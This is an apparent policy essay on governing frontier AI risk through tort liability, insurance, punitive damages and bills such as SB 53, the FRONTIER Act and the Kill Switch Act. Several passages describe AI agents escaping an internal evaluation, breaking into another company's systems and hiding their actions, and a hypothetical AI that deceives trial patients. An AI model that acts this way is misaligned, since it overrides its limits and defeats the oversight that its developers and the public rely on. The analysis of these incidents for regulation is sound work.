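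The developer's staff would die too, which might deter them even without the law. If the company has 10,000 employees who value their lives at the official $13 million each, halving a 1% risk of death is worth $650 million to them in total. They would have to value their lives at about 15 times the official figure to justify spending $10 billion on that reduction. Some probably do, but anyone who thinks a competitor will build the same model anyway has less reason to hold back.

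### Strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts most of this but still wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. The scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had described tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. His plan would change the law considerably, so it does not support the claim that existing law is enough.

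The first change is strict liability, under which claimants would not have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that American law already drops this requirement for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. Courts could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way, or state legislatures could require them to.

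This strict liability doctrine covers uncommon activities, so it fits the few companies that train frontier models better than the millions of people who use them. It could affect the direction of development because a developer would pay for harm caused by its decision to build a larger model, as well as harm caused by mistakes in building it. But strict liability only makes a case easier to win, and doesn't help when the loss is more than the defendant can pay.

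### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for losses that nobody could pay before the disaster that would cause them. He would have courts award *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, after a near miss. A near miss is a harm that is small enough to compensate but comes from the same kind of failure as a possible catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them. A few fall ill and sue. The developer released a system that deceives people to finish a task, and was lucky to find this out through limited injuries.

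*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for each claimant's punitive award:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C_P is the claimant's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and E_A is the average of E_P across all the injuries.

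Suppose the clinical-trial system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $4.4 quadrillion loss, so that N, the expected loss, is $4.4 billion. A patient who suffered $2 million of an expected $20 million in harm would receive a tenth of N, or $440 million, in punitive damages if the precautions against her injury would have done an average amount to prevent a disaster. If they would have done half as much, she would receive $220 million.

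Such awards could change the $1.4 trillion developer's decision. Suppose it also faces a 10% chance of a near miss, after which damages would take everything it has, and the same safety work halves this chance too. The expected saving from the work rises from $7 billion to $77 billion, so the developer does it.

This depends on near misses being fairly likely and having the same causes as the disaster. Weil concedes that his proposal would not work well if developers expect few near misses. He also warns that companies might eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. The formula is supposed to prevent this by giving the largest awards for injuries whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but a jury would have to estimate how much it would reduce that risk.

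The jury would also need a value for N. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and surveys of existential risk cover AI as a whole rather than a single model. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate whether a model could cause each kind of disaster and, if so, whether it would. Those estimates will be too low if the model recognises that it is being tested. If the risk were 1%, N would be $44 trillion, about 31 times the developer's value, and the award would itself be too large to pay. The developer in the example could pay N in full only if the risk were below about 1 in 3,100.

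Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. The patient's $440 million is 220 times her compensation. A statute would give companies fair warning, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

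Trout doubts that such awards would send developers a clear signal, even if courts allowed them. He thinks a company facing large and unpredictable damages might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A simpler difficulty is that punitive damages require a claimant who wants to sue. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but the victim worked with OpenAI to resolve it.

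### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance before they train or release an advanced system, with more coverage required for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could go ahead only if an insurer sold it coverage it could afford. This rule would apply before any harm occurred, even though private companies would administer it, and an insurer's refusal could stop a training run as effectively as a regulator's.

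The insurance money itself would make little difference to a large developer. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. With that much cover, the $1.4 trillion developer could expect the safety work to save it $7.1 billion instead of $7 billion. The cover would matter more to smaller developers, since a $20 billion judgment could bankrupt many of them. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so most businesses have no cover for some of the disasters people fear from AI.

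The better reason to require insurance is that insurers might supervise developers. In other industries, insurers have audited clients, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged superficial compliance. Insurance can also increase risk, because a company whose losses are covered has less reason to avoid them.

Trout thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers for catastrophic accidents. Ideally the developers would own the insurer (an arrangement called a *mutual*), so that each would share the cost of the others' recklessness. He would forbid developers to insure themselves through a subsidiary. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires one. His job gives him an interest in that conclusion, although he says his employer did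 not pay for the research.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as its main precedent. It proposes that frontier developers alone should be liable for certain catastrophes, without proof of fault but only up to a cap, and that they should have to carry insurance. The cap keeps the risk insurable, but it also leaves the largest losses with victims or taxpayers, which is the problem the insurance was supposed to solve.

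For risks too large for any insurer to cover, Trout would have the government charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and use a payment scheme to reward honest answers. The fee works even for extinction because the government collects it beforehand. At a one-in-a-million risk of the $4.4 quadrillion loss, the full fee would be $4.4 billion, about 31 times the $140 million cost of a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. At a risk of 1%, no developer could pay the full fee, so a government that accepted an estimate that high and charged the full fee would in effect ban frontier training.

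### Personal liability and injunctions

Executives could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe with their own fortunes, but they may fear personal ruin or prison more than a loss to shareholders. In *Slippery slop*, Khan wants enforcers to respond to the Hugging Face attack and similar breaches by immediately using existing civil and criminal law against AI executives.

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which is as hard to prove against an executive as against a company, but some offenses do not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. He was convicted under a food and drug statute, and Congress would have to pass a similar one for AI. Such a law might make executives more attentive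 to test environments and monitoring. It would do less to deter someone who believes a rival will build the same system if they don't.

An injunction does not depend on anyone's ability to pay, but a claimant must persuade a judge that the danger is real. In 2008, critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court later held that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough.

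*The Black Hole Case* (2009) puts the stakes in such a case at $30 quadrillion, counting six billion lives at $5 million each. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss has an expected cost of $30 million, so a judge who relied on the arithmetic alone could stop almost any experiment that someone had a frightening theory about. The collider has since run for years without causing the feared catastrophe. The case for an injunction against an AI developer would be stronger, because many of those giving the warnings work in the industry and AI agents have already escaped from tests, but the judge would still have to choose between experts whose risk estimates differ a thousandfold.

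### Harm without a defendant who will pay

A claimant must also connect the harm to the defendant. Suppose a terrorist used three chatbots and a public library to make a weapon. Each developer can argue that he would have succeeded without its model, and the best evidence may be in conversations he deleted. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that some scholars see a "responsibility gap" when AI systems behave unpredictably. Strict liability narrows that gap by removing the need to prove fault, but a claimant must still prove what caused the injury.

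Some actions contribute to the risk too indirectly for a court to hold anyone liable. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. Competitors use them to catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. This makes a disaster more likely, but Weil thinks holding the developer liable for one would be neither feasible nor appropriate. He also warns that liability won't produce enough safety research, because companies can use each other's findings without paying for them.

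Courts cannot easily make other defendants pay. An American court can rule against a foreign developer, but the claimant may collect nothing if the developer has few assets in the country. Treaties could require courts to enforce each other's judgments. Governments often have immunity from suit, and Weil expects officials to respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. If a state took over its leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its influence on them just as their systems became more powerful.

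### Whether investors would refuse the risk

Teachout extends her argument about disclosure and investors to liability, and this would answer many of these difficulties. She says in The Capitol Forum that capital markets "won't fund products that carry high liability", so a dangerous project would end before it caused any harm to sue over.

Ball describes how, by the 1980s, fear of liability had made insurance unaffordable or unobtainable for vaccine makers, aircraft makers, day-care providers and local governments. That history supports Teachout's claim that financial pressure can be powerful, but it also suggests that the pressure affects activities that benefit society as well as harmful ones.

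AI investors have so far reacted differently. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in March 2025, according to Trout, and eighteen months later it was seeking money at more than four times that valuation. Altman had already stated the risk bluntly and publicly in 2023, when he said that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Teachout could reply that investors are calm because courts have yet to impose large damages on AI companies, and that stronger law would change their minds. She may be right about moderate harms.

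Shareholders weigh a catastrophe much as the company does. They can lose only what they have invested, so a 1% chance of ruin takes about $14 billion off the value of a $1.4 trillion company, which one successful product could make up for. If the disaster killed everyone, investors would die whether or not they owned shares, and selling the shares would not protect anyone as long as someone else bought them.

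Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, looks to government instead. He thinks that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation.

Trout explains why investors' money might increase the danger. Competition makes developers fix failures that put customers off, such as invented answers. Preventing a rare disaster doesn't help sales, and a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He began his research expecting companies' inability to pay damages to be the main problem, but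 concluded that the race for market share matters more.

Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) sums up the developers' reasoning as "If I don't build it, someone else will." Liability that applied to every American developer would weaken that excuse, because a rival that went ahead would face the same damages. But this would work only for harms that the rival could afford to pay for and that left survivors who could sue.

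## Rules that put conditions on development without reversing it

Lawmakers who doubt that the threat of damages is enough can impose duties on developers before any harm occurs. Most of the rules they have justified by the risk of catastrophe don't limit the size of the model a developer can train. They require the developer to publish a plan, report accidents, hire an auditor or keep the means to turn the model off. Supporters sometimes say such rules help the industry. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, as saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" in support of the Kill Switch Act.

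### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is among the lightest of these rules. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

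No official approves the plan, so a developer can comply by writing a weak plan and keeping to it. The duty to report is also narrow. California counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, would not qualify under that clause. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether that showed such a risk.

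New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. It covers developers of about the same size as California's law does and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban.

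### Compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. These are compliance audits, which check whether a company followed its own plan.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows in detail how such an audit might work. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Neither the auditor nor the company could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The company would publish the report with redactions. These rules would make it harder for a company to lie about following its plan, but a company with a bad plan could still pass the audit.

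The bill would therefore require the largest developers to undergo a second check by hiring an *independent verification organisation*, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate. The bill considers them adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

That is a cost-benefit test, and it can permit a good deal of danger. Suppose that a model promises $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $4 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes. If the disaster in question is the $4.4 quadrillion loss from the earlier break-even calculation, the same model fails once the verifier puts its probability above

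$50 billion ÷ $4.4 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 88,000.

Nobody can estimate the chance of such an event that precisely. A verifier would have to guess or omit the worst outcomes, and a company choosing among several licensed verifiers might look for one that omits them.

To keep verifiers honest, the bill lets the department revoke the licence of any that approves inadequately protected models. But it also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without some immunity, few organisations would take the work, since a single mistake could bankrupt them.

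### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those classified as posing a *systemic risk*. It presumes a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. At the prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, based on its capabilities.

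Providers must notify the Commission, test the model, secure it against theft, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If a provider doesn't deal with a serious risk, the Commission can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

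This is much more than any American state can do under its frontier-AI law. But the duties apply only when a provider puts a model on the EU market. A developer that lost access to European customers could keep training elsewhere and using the model in its own research.

### Federal evaluation before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

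The bill does not require models to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the results were alarming, although it would then find it hard to claim in court that it had not foreseen any resulting harm. The testing is partly meant to help the government learn enough to write stricter rules. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress and prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arrive.

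Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse, like all pending bills, when the new Congress begins on 3 January. The idea will probably return. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a similar process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Government power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills would let an official interrupt a developer's work, but on different grounds. The table compares them using the July text of the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

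| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Size of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for unintended conduct; no minimum for other incidents, such as resisting shutdown |
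| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | No expiry date |
| Challenge | Expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then the courts | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, with no answer after five days counting as refusal; separate appeal to a federal court |
| Largest penalty for defiance | $10 million per violation per day; a crime if wilful | $20 million a day |

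The FRONTIER power is better suited to an existential threat because the secretary can act before anyone is hurt and can stop training and internal use as well as sales. The Kill Switch power has a lower threshold of harm but applies at a later stage. Its more useful part may be the standing duty to keep the ability to shut systems down, which a company can't improvise during an emergency. Neither bill involves a judge before an order takes effect, whereas the Cato Institute's proposal would.

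Officials have already interrupted access to frontier models without either bill. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer until 1 July. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might well prefer this procedure, since it includes written reasons, a time limit and a hearing. Officials might still restrict a model under export law by citing a different reason.

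### The FRONTIER Act from July to November

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. They introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill on 23 July, with three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
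- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, undergo annual audits and report every three months on risks from their internal use of models.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million per day. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, counts roughly five companies in the top tier. It also praises the sponsors for closing a loophole in the June draft. That draft's thresholds depended on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having to meet any requirements.

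Another weakness of the thresholds is that officials can raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill tells them to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the threshold, and those improvements call for lowering it. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, in line with some published estimates, then in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations under the Act.

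#### Pre-emption

According to the sponsors' summary, the clause in the July text that displaces state rules is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, even though it refers to "new substantive obligations", which might seem to spare laws already in force. The clause leaves generally applicable law alone, so suits such as California's nuisance claim against OpenAI could presumably continue.

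Even supporters of the federal duties worry about their timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which addressed the June draft, points out that evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist. If Congress displaced state law first, there could be a period with no working state or federal rules. Under the July text, safety plans would be due a year after enactment. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules for verifiers, and companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one, so the first assessments might be 18 months away or more. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were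 ready.

Trahan's revision of 19 November would displace only weaker state laws, which she calls "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. New York, for example, will require incident reports within 72 hours, as the July text does. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, compared with $1 million in the federal bill, but the federal bill counts each day of a violation separately. A court could reach different answers about which is more protective depending on whether it compared the two clause by clause or as a whole.

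#### AI that helps to build AI

The July text has no separate rules for recursive self-improvement. Its quarterly reports on internal use would probably reveal some of it, because a developer that uses a model to design the next one is using it internally. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the revision would add specific disclosure and audit duties and require companies to report more kinds of incidents.

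These duties would apply to the part of current AI development that worries many researchers most, but they would only put conditions on it. A company could automate all of its research as long as it disclosed this and let an auditor inspect it. The auditor would also need a way to measure recursive self-improvement, which the Institute for Security and Technology lists among the things that nobody has developed. An early rule might therefore do the most good by making companies report simple facts, such as how much of their code AI writes and who reviews it, in a form that officials can compare from year to year.

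Trahan has published only a summary of the revision, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the original in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the July text for giving employees no protected way to report violations. Outsiders learned of the July break-in because another company noticed it, but if an accident stays inside the developer, its staff may be the only people who can report it.

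### Whether the Kill Switch Act would cover the Hugging Face break-in

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced the bill on 23 July, but they did not write it in response, which may explain why it fits the case so badly. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

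The main problem is an exception for tests. An event is a "covered incident" only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws.) OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

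The text is more open to argument than that, because it defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. The Department of Homeland Security could argue that the test legally ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which need not be controlled. A court might read those words as meaning tests similar to red-teaming, in which case the department would win, but it would have to make its case during an emergency and against a company with excellent lawyers.

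The second problem is whether the bill covers unreleased models, such as one of the two in the break-in. The bill defines a covered company partly by whether it serves third parties, but it defines a covered technology as any AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. Broadband Breakfast instead says that covered systems are those offered to third parties. OpenAI sells access to its models, so if it qualifies through one of them, the duty to be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity" could extend to models it has not released.

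Whether OpenAI qualifies depends on how the bill's revenue test is read. The company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a single model, no model can qualify in the year of its release, when it is least understood. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the break-in, came out in 2026, so OpenAI earned nothing from it in 2025. If the phrase means a whole product such as ChatGPT, OpenAI passes easily. The secretary could settle this by rule, since the bill requires annual updates to both definitions.

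Even then, the break-in would have to match one of the bill's four kinds of incident. It caused no deaths and, as far as anyone has reported, far less than $100 million in damage. The agents tried to hide what they had done, which could count as concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism. The break-in could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", but that definition repeats the exception for tests and requires the system to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI might say that its agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal it gave them.

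So the claim that the bill would miss the break-in is plausible but not certain. The exception has a good purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report every instance, or risked a shutdown order over it, would test less. The sponsors could keep the exception for testing but end it as soon as a system affects a computer the developer has no permission to test. They could fix the revenue problem by counting what the company earns from all its AI systems.

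The FRONTIER Act handles this point better because it lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident with no exception for tests and, unlike California's law, does not require an injury. Its exception for evaluations covers only deception that the evaluation was designed to provoke. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report once it had reason to believe that its agents were responsible. An order to suspend the models would have been harder to justify, because the secretary would have needed to find an impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

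The Kill Switch Act also does little about models that developers publish for anyone to download. It covers companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar, which may not include offering downloads. Developers also could not shut down copies running on other people's machines.

### SB 1047 and the case for regulating uses instead

In August 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and would have had to hire auditors every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public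 safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the $140 million training run described earlier, those maximums would be $14 million and $42 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had similarly compared AI to electric motors, which can power a blender or a guided bomb. Nobody can make motors safe in general, he argued, so he would regulate the products that use them.

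Lind's case for regulating AI sector by sector depends on this position, and Congress has used the same distinction. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

Ng is right about most of what AI does. A hospital regulator knows the harm a misdiagnosis can do and can set standards for diagnostic software without considering how much computation went into it. Rules on use also suit gradual displacement better. A legislature that fears losing human judgement can reserve sentencing, benefit decisions or the use of lethal force for people.

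Misuse is harder for this view to address. Building a biological weapon is already a forbidden use, and someone who intends to build one will ignore another rule. The developer can refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and test safeguards before release, so a law meant to prevent the crime has to impose some duties on the developer. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, it loses most of those chances.

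Rules that cover only customers' uses offer no protection if a system escapes during testing, before it has any customers. A rule could cover the developer's own tests and research by counting them as "use", as the FRONTIER Act does when it refers to internal use. But such a rule would apply to frontier developers before release because of what their models might do, and that is most of what opponents of regulating models reject.

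Newsom's complaint about size is stronger, because compute is a rough guide to danger and gets worse as algorithms improve. But with a compute threshold, a company knows before it starts training whether the rule will apply. A threshold based on capabilities would be more accurate, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether it was covered. The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate other models, which seems a sensible compromise.

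After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. They recommended transparency and outside scrutiny. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It still regulates models, with the same 10²⁶ threshold, but drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on releasing dangerous models.

### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

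Most of what SB 53 left out has since reappeared in other laws and bills. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, the FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers and a power to suspend, and the Kill Switch Act would require the ability to shut systems down. Wiener has won a seat in Congress, where he proposes federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. This suggests that a weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass.

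Disclosure and audit rules might make further regulation easier. Incident reports give legislators facts to act on, and audits create a profession that knows how to inspect frontier developers. Companies that already comply in one state have less to lose from a national rule that also binds their rivals. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, sees support for disclosure and outside audits from both large developers and safety advocates. A bill that began with a ban would not have support from both groups.

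American drug law developed in roughly this way. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly prohibited false labels. In 1938 Congress required makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it required evidence that they worked. But the weak law did not lead to the stronger ones on its own. The 1938 law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and the 1962 law followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide.

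Sceptics fear that a weak law would satisfy public demand for action while leaving the danger in place. Their best example is probably the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It allowed some 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without new tests, and its standard for banning one was so demanding that a court threw out most of an asbestos ban in 1991. Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016.

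Some AI legislation has also been weakened. New York cut its bill back towards California's lighter law. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect, with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

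Opinion polls give little sign so far that the public regards the matter as settled. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. California's law was by then in force or about to be, but many respondents had probably never heard of it. A federal law with a presidential signing ceremony would be much harder to miss.

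The terms of pre-emption probably matter more than any general tendency of weak laws. If a modest federal law sets a floor, states can still try stronger rules, and Congress can copy what works. If it sets a ceiling, states can't do this, and Congress has to act again before anything improves. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it pre-empts state law.

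The argument for starting small also depends on how much time there is. Drug law took 56 years to go from requiring honest labels to requiring proof that a medicine works. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly can accept a few years of published plans and redacted audits while officials learn the subject. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. On that estimate, if the first law mainly prepares for a later one, the later one may come too late, even if it is good.

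## Pauses, bans and the directions they would leave open

People who think a mild first law would come too late have proposed stopping or slowing frontier training before settling the detailed rules. The computing power they would allow ranges from eight chips to a billion-dollar training run. Some of the proposals also describe the kinds of AI that developers should build instead.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

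Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate version (S. 5493) on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) a day later. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sanders's office issued that day, calls the legislation "forthcoming". Both versions are in committee and will lapse in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from "day 1".

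The bill is named for its permanent ban on superintelligence, but its temporary pause on advanced AI would have the larger immediate effect because it covers models that companies are training now.

#### The 10²⁵ threshold

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, The Standard reports. That is the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. For a language model, researchers usually estimate training computation as

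6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In the table, the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and the other two come from the formula.

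| Model | Released | Training operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 |

The pause would therefore cover models well below the current frontier. This bill would stop laboratories from training another model like GPT-4, while the 2023 open letter asked them only not to train more powerful ones. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, and many people use such models daily.

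The threshold would also miss some capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on DeepSeek-V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best released model on several tests of mathematics and programming. An American company could have built R1 without violating the pause.

More models will fall below the threshold as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, a developer could match Grok 3 with 10²⁵ operations in the second half of 2028, about three and a half years after its release. The bill requires the secretary of the new department to adjust the threshold every year, which could correct for this if the secretary is willing to lower it.

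#### Freezing models that people already use

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of data.) Companies could not change the models they had already released, but could apparently keep them in service. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* tells users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots.

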